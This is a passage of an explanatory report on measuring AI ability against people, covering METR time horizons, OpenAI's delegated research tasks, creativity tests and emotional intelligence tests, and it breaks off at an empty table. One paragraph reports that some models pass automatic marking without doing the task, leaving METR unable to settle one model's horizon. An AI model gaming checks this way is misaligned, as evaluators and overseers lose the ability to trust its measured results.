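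Even measured times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for this. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 hours or 37. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

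The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of these variations. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's results rest on a small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. Such a sample distorts the hours on the chart much more than the slope, unless stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the slope too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

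The results also depend on the choice of tasks and, to a lesser extent in METR's January update, on the testing software. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, and compared the old and new versions on the original tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and on the enlarged task set the old and new software gave nearly the same horizons.

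Cheating has made a larger difference than either. Some models pass the automatic marking without doing the task. According to Metavert, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

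### Why 16 hours is not twice as good as 8

Working time is a ratio scale, so a 16-hour task really is twice as long as an eight-hour one. It doesn't follow that an AI with a 16-hour horizon is twice as able. Take two invented AIs with horizons of 8 and 16 hours and the same steepness as before, β = 0.6:

| Human time for the task | AI with an 8-hour horizon | AI with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
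| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 35% |

The second AI succeeds more often than the first at every task length, but never twice as often, and on one-hour tasks their success rates are nearly the same. The horizon does not include the AI's own working time, so a longer horizon does not mean that the second AI works faster or can run unattended for 16 hours.

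Equal proportional increases in the horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI models with item-response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty depends on which AIs solved the task as well as on how long people took.

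Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for an AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. METR's formula treats these two jumps as equal. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for the flat stretch, better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

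Nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks much longer than 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that horizons rise sharply with little change in ability, or steepen, so that real progress barely lengthens them.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good measure of the models' relative ability, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

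### From an average task to a particular job

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and results can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which of these groups a particular two-hour task falls into.

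Time horizons also depend on the field. METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across the whole range of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method doesn't work, because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite this problem in METR's attempt to extend the method to understanding videos, and in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economic tasks. If task length doesn't predict success, the length at which an AI succeeds half the time is not a useful description of that AI.

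METR compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, whereas most professionals already know their company's code, clients and habits. When Kwa and colleagues tested the difference on a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

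METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs, since each has clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using factors such as novelty and limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Success rates improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that the trend holds for messy work, though no automatically marked task is as messy as a real project.

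In November 2026, METR extended its tests to work that a program can't easily mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but poorly where nobody can quickly tell what a correct answer is.

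### Success on delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured success on work that its own researchers hand over to agents. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, group the tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Estimated human time | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

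These tasks come from real work, so they include vague instructions and unfamiliar code. The agents completed 46% of them, but there is no human baseline for comparison. If researchers working alone would finish 90% of the same tasks in the time allowed, the agents would be at 51% of the researchers' level. If researchers would finish 60%, the agents would be at 77%. The human times are also estimates.

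Success also varied by type of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, but only 25% of work on code for running finished models. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If one in ten delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, agents would complete about 30% of them. If researchers learned what agents are good at and made monitoring half of what they delegate, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI accepts that part of the rise since March may have come from changes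 in what researchers delegate.

We can roughly convert OpenAI's figures to a time horizon by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and drawing a logistic curve through them. The 50% point rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to METR's pace, although two points are too few to test how well the curve fits.

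The horizons are much shorter than on METR's chart, however. Naam's November 2026 newsletter article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates for current models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do.

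The factor of 33 is less certain than the 16 minutes because Naam extended METR's scale to newer models using their scores on a general index of AI ability. This assumes that the old relationship between the scale and the index still holds. With METR's measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, the factor is about 12.

A factor of 12 is also within the range that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. If OpenAI's "two hours" is the time for a researcher who already knows the project, and METR's is the time for someone capable who is new to it, the different reference groups could explain much of the gap, and both measurements could be right. Naam accepts that knowing the project can make as much as a tenfold difference, but thinks the discrepancy is too large for that to explain. OpenAI could test this by timing its own staff and outside contractors on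 a sample of the tasks its researchers delegate.

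## Creativity: word tests, expert judges and sameness

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a story is good. Psychologists commonly call a work creative if it is both novel and of high quality. A string of random letters is novel and a copied poem may be excellent, but neither is creative.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* discusses this definition when explaining why creativity is not one of its ten faculties. Quality is subjective, differs from field to field, and is especially hard to judge in work with entirely new features. The paper adds that novelty and quality are arguably general features of intelligent behaviour, so creativity may be difficult to isolate. It proposes instead to test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as world knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility, which includes coming up with many distinct ideas.

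Other researchers do score creativity, using word tests, judges' ratings of finished work, or the variety in a large set of outputs. The same model can score above people on one of these measures and far below them on another.

### Naming ten unrelated words

Many word tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce varied answers to an open question. One of the most widely used is the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson, Nahas and colleagues introduced in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021). The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. Most people finish in about a minute and a half, and a computer scores the list:

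1. It keeps the first seven valid words, so a few spelling mistakes don't matter.
2. It looks up each word in GloVe, a language model built from the text of billions of web pages, which represents a word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions.
3. It calculates the distance between the two words in each of the 21 possible pairs, as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
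4. It averages the 21 distances and multiplies by 100.

DAT score = 100 × (1/21) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Olson and colleagues give three real answers as examples:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body | 50 |
| bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree | 78 |
| hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin | 95 |

In the list that scored 78, "shoes" and "bag" are 50 points apart, while "feast" and "office" are 92 apart. The scale runs from 0 to 200 in theory, but most people score between 65 and 90.

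### GPT-4 and 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people from English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex. Each model took the test 500 times. Several models outscored the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people. The models date from January 2023 to June 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover newer ones.

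GPT-4 did best in the main comparison. With its temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) at the highest level tested, it averaged 85.6 and beat 72% of people. Its average can still be lower than that of the top half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half's average is at about the 79th percentile of everyone, and the top tenth's is at about the 96th.

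Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same test. They used a different setting, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word, but differences in who took the test could also explain much of the gap. Average human scores differ between studies, including *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* and Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026). The table shows where a score of 85.6 falls in four groups. The 72nd percentile is a direct count, and the other percentiles are estimates from a bell curve.

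| Human group | Average (standard deviation) | Percentile of 85.6 |
|---|---|---|
| *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* | 77.0 (6.1) | 92nd |
| Olson and colleagues | 78.4 (6.4) | 87th |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 80.9 (6.6) | 76th |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | not given | 72nd |

The studies score slightly different numbers of words, but a four-point difference in the human average is enough to move the same model by 16 percentiles. The 100,000 people took the test on its website after hearing about it from the news, social media or friends. People who seek out a creativity test may well be better at it than the general public.

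People and AI models can also have the same average score but a different spread. Researchers including Dawei Wang and Haipeng Shen of the University of Hong Kong gave the DAT to about 10,000 people and collected some 200,000 answers from AI models. Both groups averaged about 79, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' only from about 70 to 85. The ratio of averages would therefore put AI at 100% of human creativity, although the best people scored well above every model. The study's abstract, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that models' scores dropped when they were told to answer as if they were Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie.

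Larger models do somewhat better. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On average, a tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the standard deviation among people, and the gains shrank as models grew.

### Random words score higher

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared leading models with a program that picks nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. The study replaced GloVe with a newer distance measure that is less sensitive to rare words. No family of models beat the random program at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when simply told to maximise their DAT score.

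The DAT measures novelty but not quality. This matters less for people, who find it hard to name unrelated words because each word brings related ones to mind. A program that picks words from a dictionary has no such difficulty, so its high score is not evidence of creativity. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models score higher with the DAT instructions than when asked for any ten words, which shows that the models follow the instructions but not that they are creative.

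Nakajima and colleagues propose a version that also tests appropriateness. The model gets a cue word and must name ten nouns that differ from each other but relate to the cue, so random words fail. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller model families often did best on this version, while the more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied answers.

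### Uses for a paper clip

In the older Alternative Uses Task, people list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick or a paper clip. Judges typically count the uses (fluency) and the different categories they fall into (flexibility), and rate how rare each use is among all the answers (originality), so originality scores depend on who else took the test and when. Olson and colleagues point out that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone went from a rare answer to one of the most common in a decade.

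Computers can instead score originality by semantic distance, but wording then affects the score. "Do a collage" and "cut out pieces to glue to a poster for a collage" get different scores for the same idea. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) limits this problem by having models list uses for a rope in phrases of one to five words.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies, 21 of which compared AI directly with people, giving 100 comparisons. Results are given as Hedges' g, the AI average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts g to a percentile, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

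| Comparison | Hedges' g | Share of people the average AI result beats |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 comparisons | −0.05 | 48% |
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.86 | 80% |
| Consequences Task (imagining the results of an unlikely event) | 1.22 | 89% |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | 24% |
| AI against laypeople | 0.92 | 82% |
| AI against academics | −0.22 | 41% |

The overall result suggests that AI and people are equally creative, but it averages large wins on short tests with large losses on writing. It is also fragile. Of the 100 comparisons Holzner and colleagues list, 52 come from a single paper, so they probably share participants and judges. Holzner and colleagues checked that no single comparison drove the result, but that check never removed all 52 together. They also found signs that studies favourable to AI were missing from the literature. Correcting for this raised g from −0.05 to 0.36,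 which would put the average AI result ahead of 64% of people.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A newer review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), found that models beat the average person on divergent-thinking tests in most independent comparisons, with g between about 0.5 and 2.6. It also found that the best people still do better than the models when the human sample is large, and that part of the models' advantage depends on how many answers they give. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (Carolus, Koch and Feng, 2025) found that the comparison also depends on how much time people spend and what instructions they get.

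### Do test scores predict creative achievement?

The DAT is fairly reliable in people. When the same people took it twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.73. Its correlation with originality on the Alternative Uses Task, another short laboratory test, was only about 0.32. A person at the 72nd percentile on the DAT would therefore be expected to rank at only about the 57th percentile for originality on that task.

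It is less clear whether either test predicts real achievement, such as publishing novels or patenting inventions. Zhuo and colleagues cite research in which divergent thinking predicts it, but Huang and colleagues list the gap between laboratory tasks and real-world achievement as one of the field's persistent problems. Olson told Medical Xpress (2021), in *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'*, that the DAT measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

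A link found in people may not hold for AI. GPT-4 beat the average person on the DAT, but when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had it write haikus and film synopses, its texts covered a narrower range of meanings than human ones. The human writers were probably more practised than the public who took the DAT, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but a claim about "expert" creativity requires this kind of comparison.

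### Judging finished work

Readers can judge quality as well as novelty, so their ratings measure creativity more directly. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) used 200 product ideas that MBA students had written in 2021, before chatbots were common, so the human baseline certainly had no AI help. Each idea was for a physical product that would sell to college students for $50 or less. GPT-4 wrote another 200, half of them after being given six good ideas from earlier classes.

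About 20 college-age Americans then rated each idea without knowing whether it came from AI. They chose one of five options, ranging from "definitely would not purchase" (0%) to "definitely would purchase" (100%). A separate group rated how novel the ideas were.

| Measure | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
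| Ideas in the top 40 by purchase intent | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

When given examples, GPT-4 scored 122% of the students' level on purchase intent and 89% on novelty. Across both batches, its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to reach the top tenth, because a modest rise in the average moves many more ideas past a high cut-off.

Even the 122% depends on how we number the answers. If the five options counted as 1 to 5 instead of 0% to 100%, the averages would be 2.62 for the students and 2.97 for GPT-4, and the ratio would be 114%. The same answers give different ratios because the scale has no true zero.

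Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether writing style explained the AI's higher ratings. They had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, and the ratings rose by less than one point, too little to distinguish from chance. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the ideas themselves. No rater saw both versions of an idea, so the test also roughly shows how consistent the ratings are. The two versions' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.53. If two groups of raters agree only that much, about a third of the ideas in one group's top tenth would also be in the other's. This inconsistency doesn't favour the AI or the students, but it makes it hard to say which idea is best.

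These raters were potential customers, who are sensible judges of a product for students but not experts in design. Studies with expert judges have had conflicting results on novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues cite one, by Boussioux and colleagues, in which AI-assisted business ideas scored higher than people's for strategic viability but lower for novelty. In another, by Joosten and colleagues, ChatGPT's packaging ideas scored higher than those of professionals for novelty, but only one expert judged them, and one person's taste may not be typical. Even on office work, GDPval's professional graders agreed only 71% of the time, and judges of fiction probably disagree more.

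The gap between AI and professionals is biggest in creative writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite research using the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of pass-or-fail criteria for short stories, in which AI stories passed 3 to 10 times less often than professional writers' stories, or 10% to 33% of the professional level. The models tested are now several generations old.

Blind judging matters because a judge who knows that AI wrote a story may mark it up or down for that reason alone. Researchers could measure this effect by giving two panels the same stories, one with the true author labels and the other with the labels swapped. Hiding the labels is not always enough, since the GDPval graders sometimes recognised a model from its style.

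### Many good ideas that are alike

Ratings of single works don't show whether a model can produce a second good idea that differs from its first. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant", compared with 1.4% for "car", the most common word in people's lists. When the Hong Kong researchers drew 1,000 words at random from people and 1,000 from AI, the human sample contained 577 different words and the AI sample contained 181, or 31% as many.

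Terwiesch and colleagues measured the same thing in product ideas by turning each description into a vector and averaging the similarity between all pairs. For example, the ideas for a book holder for more comfortable reading and an adjustable laptop stand are close together, while a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack is far from both. GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students', and the same was true when Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three other studies, with differences ranging from small to very large.

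This comparison partly reflects the test design. Each of GPT-4's 500 DAT lists came from a new conversation, with no memory of its previous answers, so the test compared 500 answers from one model with answers from 500 different people. That is the right comparison if millions of people put similar requests to the same chatbot, but it is less relevant to someone who wants 20 ideas in one conversation and can tell the model not to repeat itself.

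Switching models only partly solves the problem. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes a study in which Emily Wenger of Duke University and Yoed Kenett gave three verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Answers from different models resembled each other more than answers from different people did, according to heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. Terwiesch and colleagues found that variety increased when they combined ideas from several companies' models, used newer models, or assigned the model different personas in prompts. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 brought AI close to the students' coverage, though it still rarely produced some kinds of idea the students had thought of.

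Each idea in a set can be better than the average person's idea, while the set as a whole is less varied than a set of people's ideas. In an invented example, ten people each propose one product, an AI proposes ten, and judges rate all twenty out of 10.

| | Ten people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Average rating | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Best rating | 9 | 7 |
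| Different problems addressed | 10 | 3 |

All ten AI ideas beat the human average, and the AI's average is 133% of the human one. But its best idea is only 78% as good as the best human idea, and its ideas address 30% as many problems as the human ones. A company that will develop only one product should care most about the best idea, so in this example it should get its ideas from people. In Terwiesch and colleagues' real data, GPT-4 also had most of the best ideas, so a company would have lost less by relying on it.

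People who use AI as a helper face the same trade-off. In Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis, people working with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less varied as a group (g = −0.86). The result on variety comes from only six experiments.

### What "80% of human expert creativity" could mean

If we call the top tenth of people on the DAT experts, Olson and colleagues' average and standard deviation imply that experts would average about 89.5. Scoring 80% of that, or 71.6, is clearly worse than average, since about six in seven members of the public score higher. The average person is at 88% of the expert level, and the person who listed seven body parts is at 56%.

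*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) shows the same compression on a different word-association test. The leading models matched the general public but scored below the best-performing people. Even so, the best model reached 97% of the best person's score (0.8251 against 0.8501).

Subtracting a floor score usually helps with this problem, but on the DAT the natural floor is a list of random words. Under Nakajima and colleagues' scoring, random words scored higher than every model family, so the models' human-normalised scores would be zero or negative if people outscored the random words. If people didn't, the scores would be meaningless, as in the Atari game Video Pinball.

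For variety, the percentage depends on the sample size. In a single ten-word list, a person and a model usually both give ten different words, so the model scores 100%. In a sample of 1,000 words, it scored 31%. A claim that a model is "80% as varied as people" should therefore include the number of outputs counted.

Judges' preferences give the most usable percentage. Suppose editors read pairs of short stories, one by a published author and one by a model, without knowing which is which. Since parity is a 50% win rate, a model that won 40% of comparisons would be at 80% of parity. That claim could be tested as long as it included the kind of story, the editors and the number of pairs. The model could still reach 40% with the same plot every time, so the editors would also need to read a large batch of its stories together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI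 creativity in levels instead of percentages, and these levels come up again among the forecasts.

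## Emotional intelligence: test scores and felt empathy

Psychologists who treat emotional intelligence as an ability define it as how well someone reasons about emotions and emotional information. A looser popular meaning includes traits such as optimism and motivation, which ability tests leave out. Researchers have compared AI with people on this ability by giving both the same multiple-choice tests and by asking readers how empathic written replies feel. AI has usually beaten the human baseline on both measures, but the tests' answer keys come from expert opinion and theory, and the empathy ratings come mostly from onlookers instead of the person seeking help.

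### How the tests work

Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, divide emotional intelligence into four parts: perceiving emotions, for example in faces; connecting them with bodily sensations and ways of thinking; understanding what causes them and how they change; and managing them in oneself and others. They consider emotional intelligence one of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The AGI score is also based on this theory but has no separate category for emotional intelligence.

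Tests of understanding and managing emotions typically describe a short scene and offer several answers. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief (the correct answer) or sadness.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models: DeepSeek V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The human baseline came from the tests' original validation studies.

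| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the right answers | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (44 questions) | The best action for someone in a distressing situation | Expert judgement | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| STEU (42) | The emotion a situation would cause, or its cause | A theory of how people appraise events | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| GEMOK-Blends (20) | The two emotions someone is feeling | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 180 online workers |
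| GECo Regulation (28) | Two of four thoughts about a problem at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 149 people |
| GECo Management (20) | How to respond to an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | The same 149 people |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. They also tended to get the same questions right, so their results are closer to one repeated result than to six independent ones.

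### 145%, 186% or 600%

Dividing 81 by 56 gives 145%, but this doesn't account for the points earned by guessing. Guessing earns 25% on the STEM, which has four options, and 20% on the three tests with five. On GECo Regulation it earns 50%, because two of the four thoughts are helpful and a test-taker who picks one of them gets half a point. Guessing averages 27% across the five tests, so the human-normalised score is (81 − 27) / (56 − 27) = 186%.

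| Test | Guessing | People | Models | Raw ratio | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 52% | 78% | 150% | 196% |
| STEU | 20% | 60% | 78% | 130% | 145% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 67% | 85% | 127% | 138% |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 86% | 154% | 600% |
| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 75% | 167% | 220% |

The models score 600% on GECo Regulation because people barely beat guessing on it, just as the human tester barely beat random play in Video Pinball. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same test to 95 other people, who averaged 54%. Using that average as the baseline raises the models' score to 900%. On GECo Management, 97 new people averaged 54%, compared with 45% for the earlier group, which lowers the models' score from 220% to 162%.

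The two GECo tests have a more basic problem. They ask what the test-taker would think or do, so a person who admits to brooding over an unfair boss loses points. A language model has no boss, so its answer can't describe how it copes with one. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from comparing people's habits with a model's knowledge of good advice.

Neither 145% nor 186% is a share of human emotional intelligence. The scores are not on a ratio scale, and the people tested were mostly students and online workers, so their results do not show how a trained counsellor would do. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that a correct answer there may be wrong in other cultures.

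### Who decides the right answer

Designers of emotional intelligence tests have to decide which answers count as correct, because questions about emotions, unlike arithmetic problems, don't have answers that anyone can check. Mayer and colleagues describe several ways of deciding.

The original version of their test, the MSCEIT, could be scored by general consensus, which gives each answer a mark equal to the share of people who chose it. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. Picking A earns 0.6 points and picking B earns 0.3, even if B shows a better grasp of the situation. The average person gets 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A program that always picks the most popular answer gets 0.6, the highest possible score and about 130% of the human average.

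Such a program would look "superhuman" only because it gives the typical answer more consistently than any one person does. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to predict the typical answer well.

Majority scoring can also reward answers that take no skill. For *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (2014), Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues gave the MSCEIT to 729 people in Belgium. Two sections of the test ask how strongly a face or picture expresses a given emotion, and on 43 of the 50 questions in those sections, the most common answer was that the emotion was absent. A program that always gave this answer would match the most common answer on 86% of the 50 questions.

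Using the most common answer as the key can also bias scores. Barchard and Russell showed in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* that it puts smaller groups at a disadvantage. If a sample has more women than men, for example, women's preferences will tend to decide the questions where the two groups differ.

Fiori and colleagues found that scores based on expert opinion and on majority opinion correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across the parts of the MSCEIT, so using experts changes the scores little. They also doubt that there is always one best answer. Hiding anger at a supervisor's criticism may be wise for someone who wants to keep a good relationship with them, but unwise for someone who wants to protect their own self-esteem.

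The test's creators defended their scoring in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012) but used another method for the 2025 revision. Eight psychologists consulted research summaries, discussed their disagreements and dropped questions that had no clear answer. This should make the scoring key more reliable, but it also removes ambiguous situations, where a skilled counsellor might have the biggest advantage over a beginner.

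None of the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used relies on majority opinion, so the 130% example does not apply to them directly. But a perfect score would only mean complete agreement with the experts or theory behind the answer key. The tests can show that a model agrees with the key more often than students do, but not that it understands emotions better than the experts, because every disagreement with the key counts as the model's mistake.

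Individual experts would probably not score 100% either, since experts disagree. The models would be level with counsellors who averaged 80%, but well behind counsellors who averaged 95%. Giving the five tests to a hundred counsellors would be a cheap way to find out how they compare.

### Questions written by ChatGPT

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new questions with answers, after it had answered the originals and seen the correct answers to those it missed. To check for copying, they asked 434 people to compare the scenes in the new questions with the old ones. For 88% of the new scenes, the raters saw no close match.

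Another 467 people, split among the five tests, then took both the original version and ChatGPT's. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, and Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the two sets were equally difficult overall. But difficulty differed on individual tests. People scored 69% on a short form of the original STEM and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was so easy that its scores hardly distinguished between people. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version.

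ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, so that 47% is the rate at which people agreed with ChatGPT-4. The new questions may have been harder, or some of ChatGPT-4's answers may have been wrong. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the same is true when a model disagrees with an answer key written by experts.

### From choosing an answer to holding a conversation

The full question lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, lowered six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. A drop of that size would leave the models at 74% on the emotional tests, well above the human average of 56%.

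Copyright restricts publication of the questions in GECo Regulation, yet the models got 72% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on it, compared with 71% to 73% on the STEM and STEU. We would expect a larger difference if they had mostly been recalling published questions. This is further evidence, but only indirect, because the tests differ in other ways and the restricted questions may have leaked.

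A more serious limit is that a multiple-choice question gives the test-taker a description of the situation, the relevant facts and a list of possible responses. A person in distress may leave out the important part, misdescribe their own feelings or change their mind halfway through. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists tone of voice, body language, cooperation and negotiation under social cognition, and a written scene with five options tests none of these directly.

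Some evidence suggests that models' emotional skills do not carry over evenly. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes these skills as fragmented across perception, cognition and interaction. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that storing information about a user in a model's memory altered its emotional reasoning. The study gave models the STEU and a version of the STEM rewritten as requests for advice, such as a user saying they are anxious about a presentation, and varied the user profile in memory, which should not affect the correct answers.

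The tests may also understate AI's advantage in consistency. Schlegel and colleagues point out that people often do worse in real life than they could, because they are tired, in a bad mood or busy with something else. The models' scores varied little over ten attempts. A written test would miss it if a counsellor knew the right response but failed to give it at the end of a long day.

### Whose reply feels more empathic?

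In studies of felt empathy, people usually rate a clinician's reply and a chatbot's reply to the same real patient question, without knowing who wrote which. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such comparisons from 2023 and 2024. AI scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two.

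In a pooled analysis of 13 studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, AI replies were rated on average 0.87 standard deviations more empathic than clinicians' replies (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Howcroft and colleagues convert this to a 73% chance that a reader would find the chatbot's reply more empathic than the clinician's, in effect an estimated win rate. The conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve. The table applies it to some of the individual studies.

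| Comparison | AI's advantage (standard deviations) | Estimated AI win rate |
|---|---|---|
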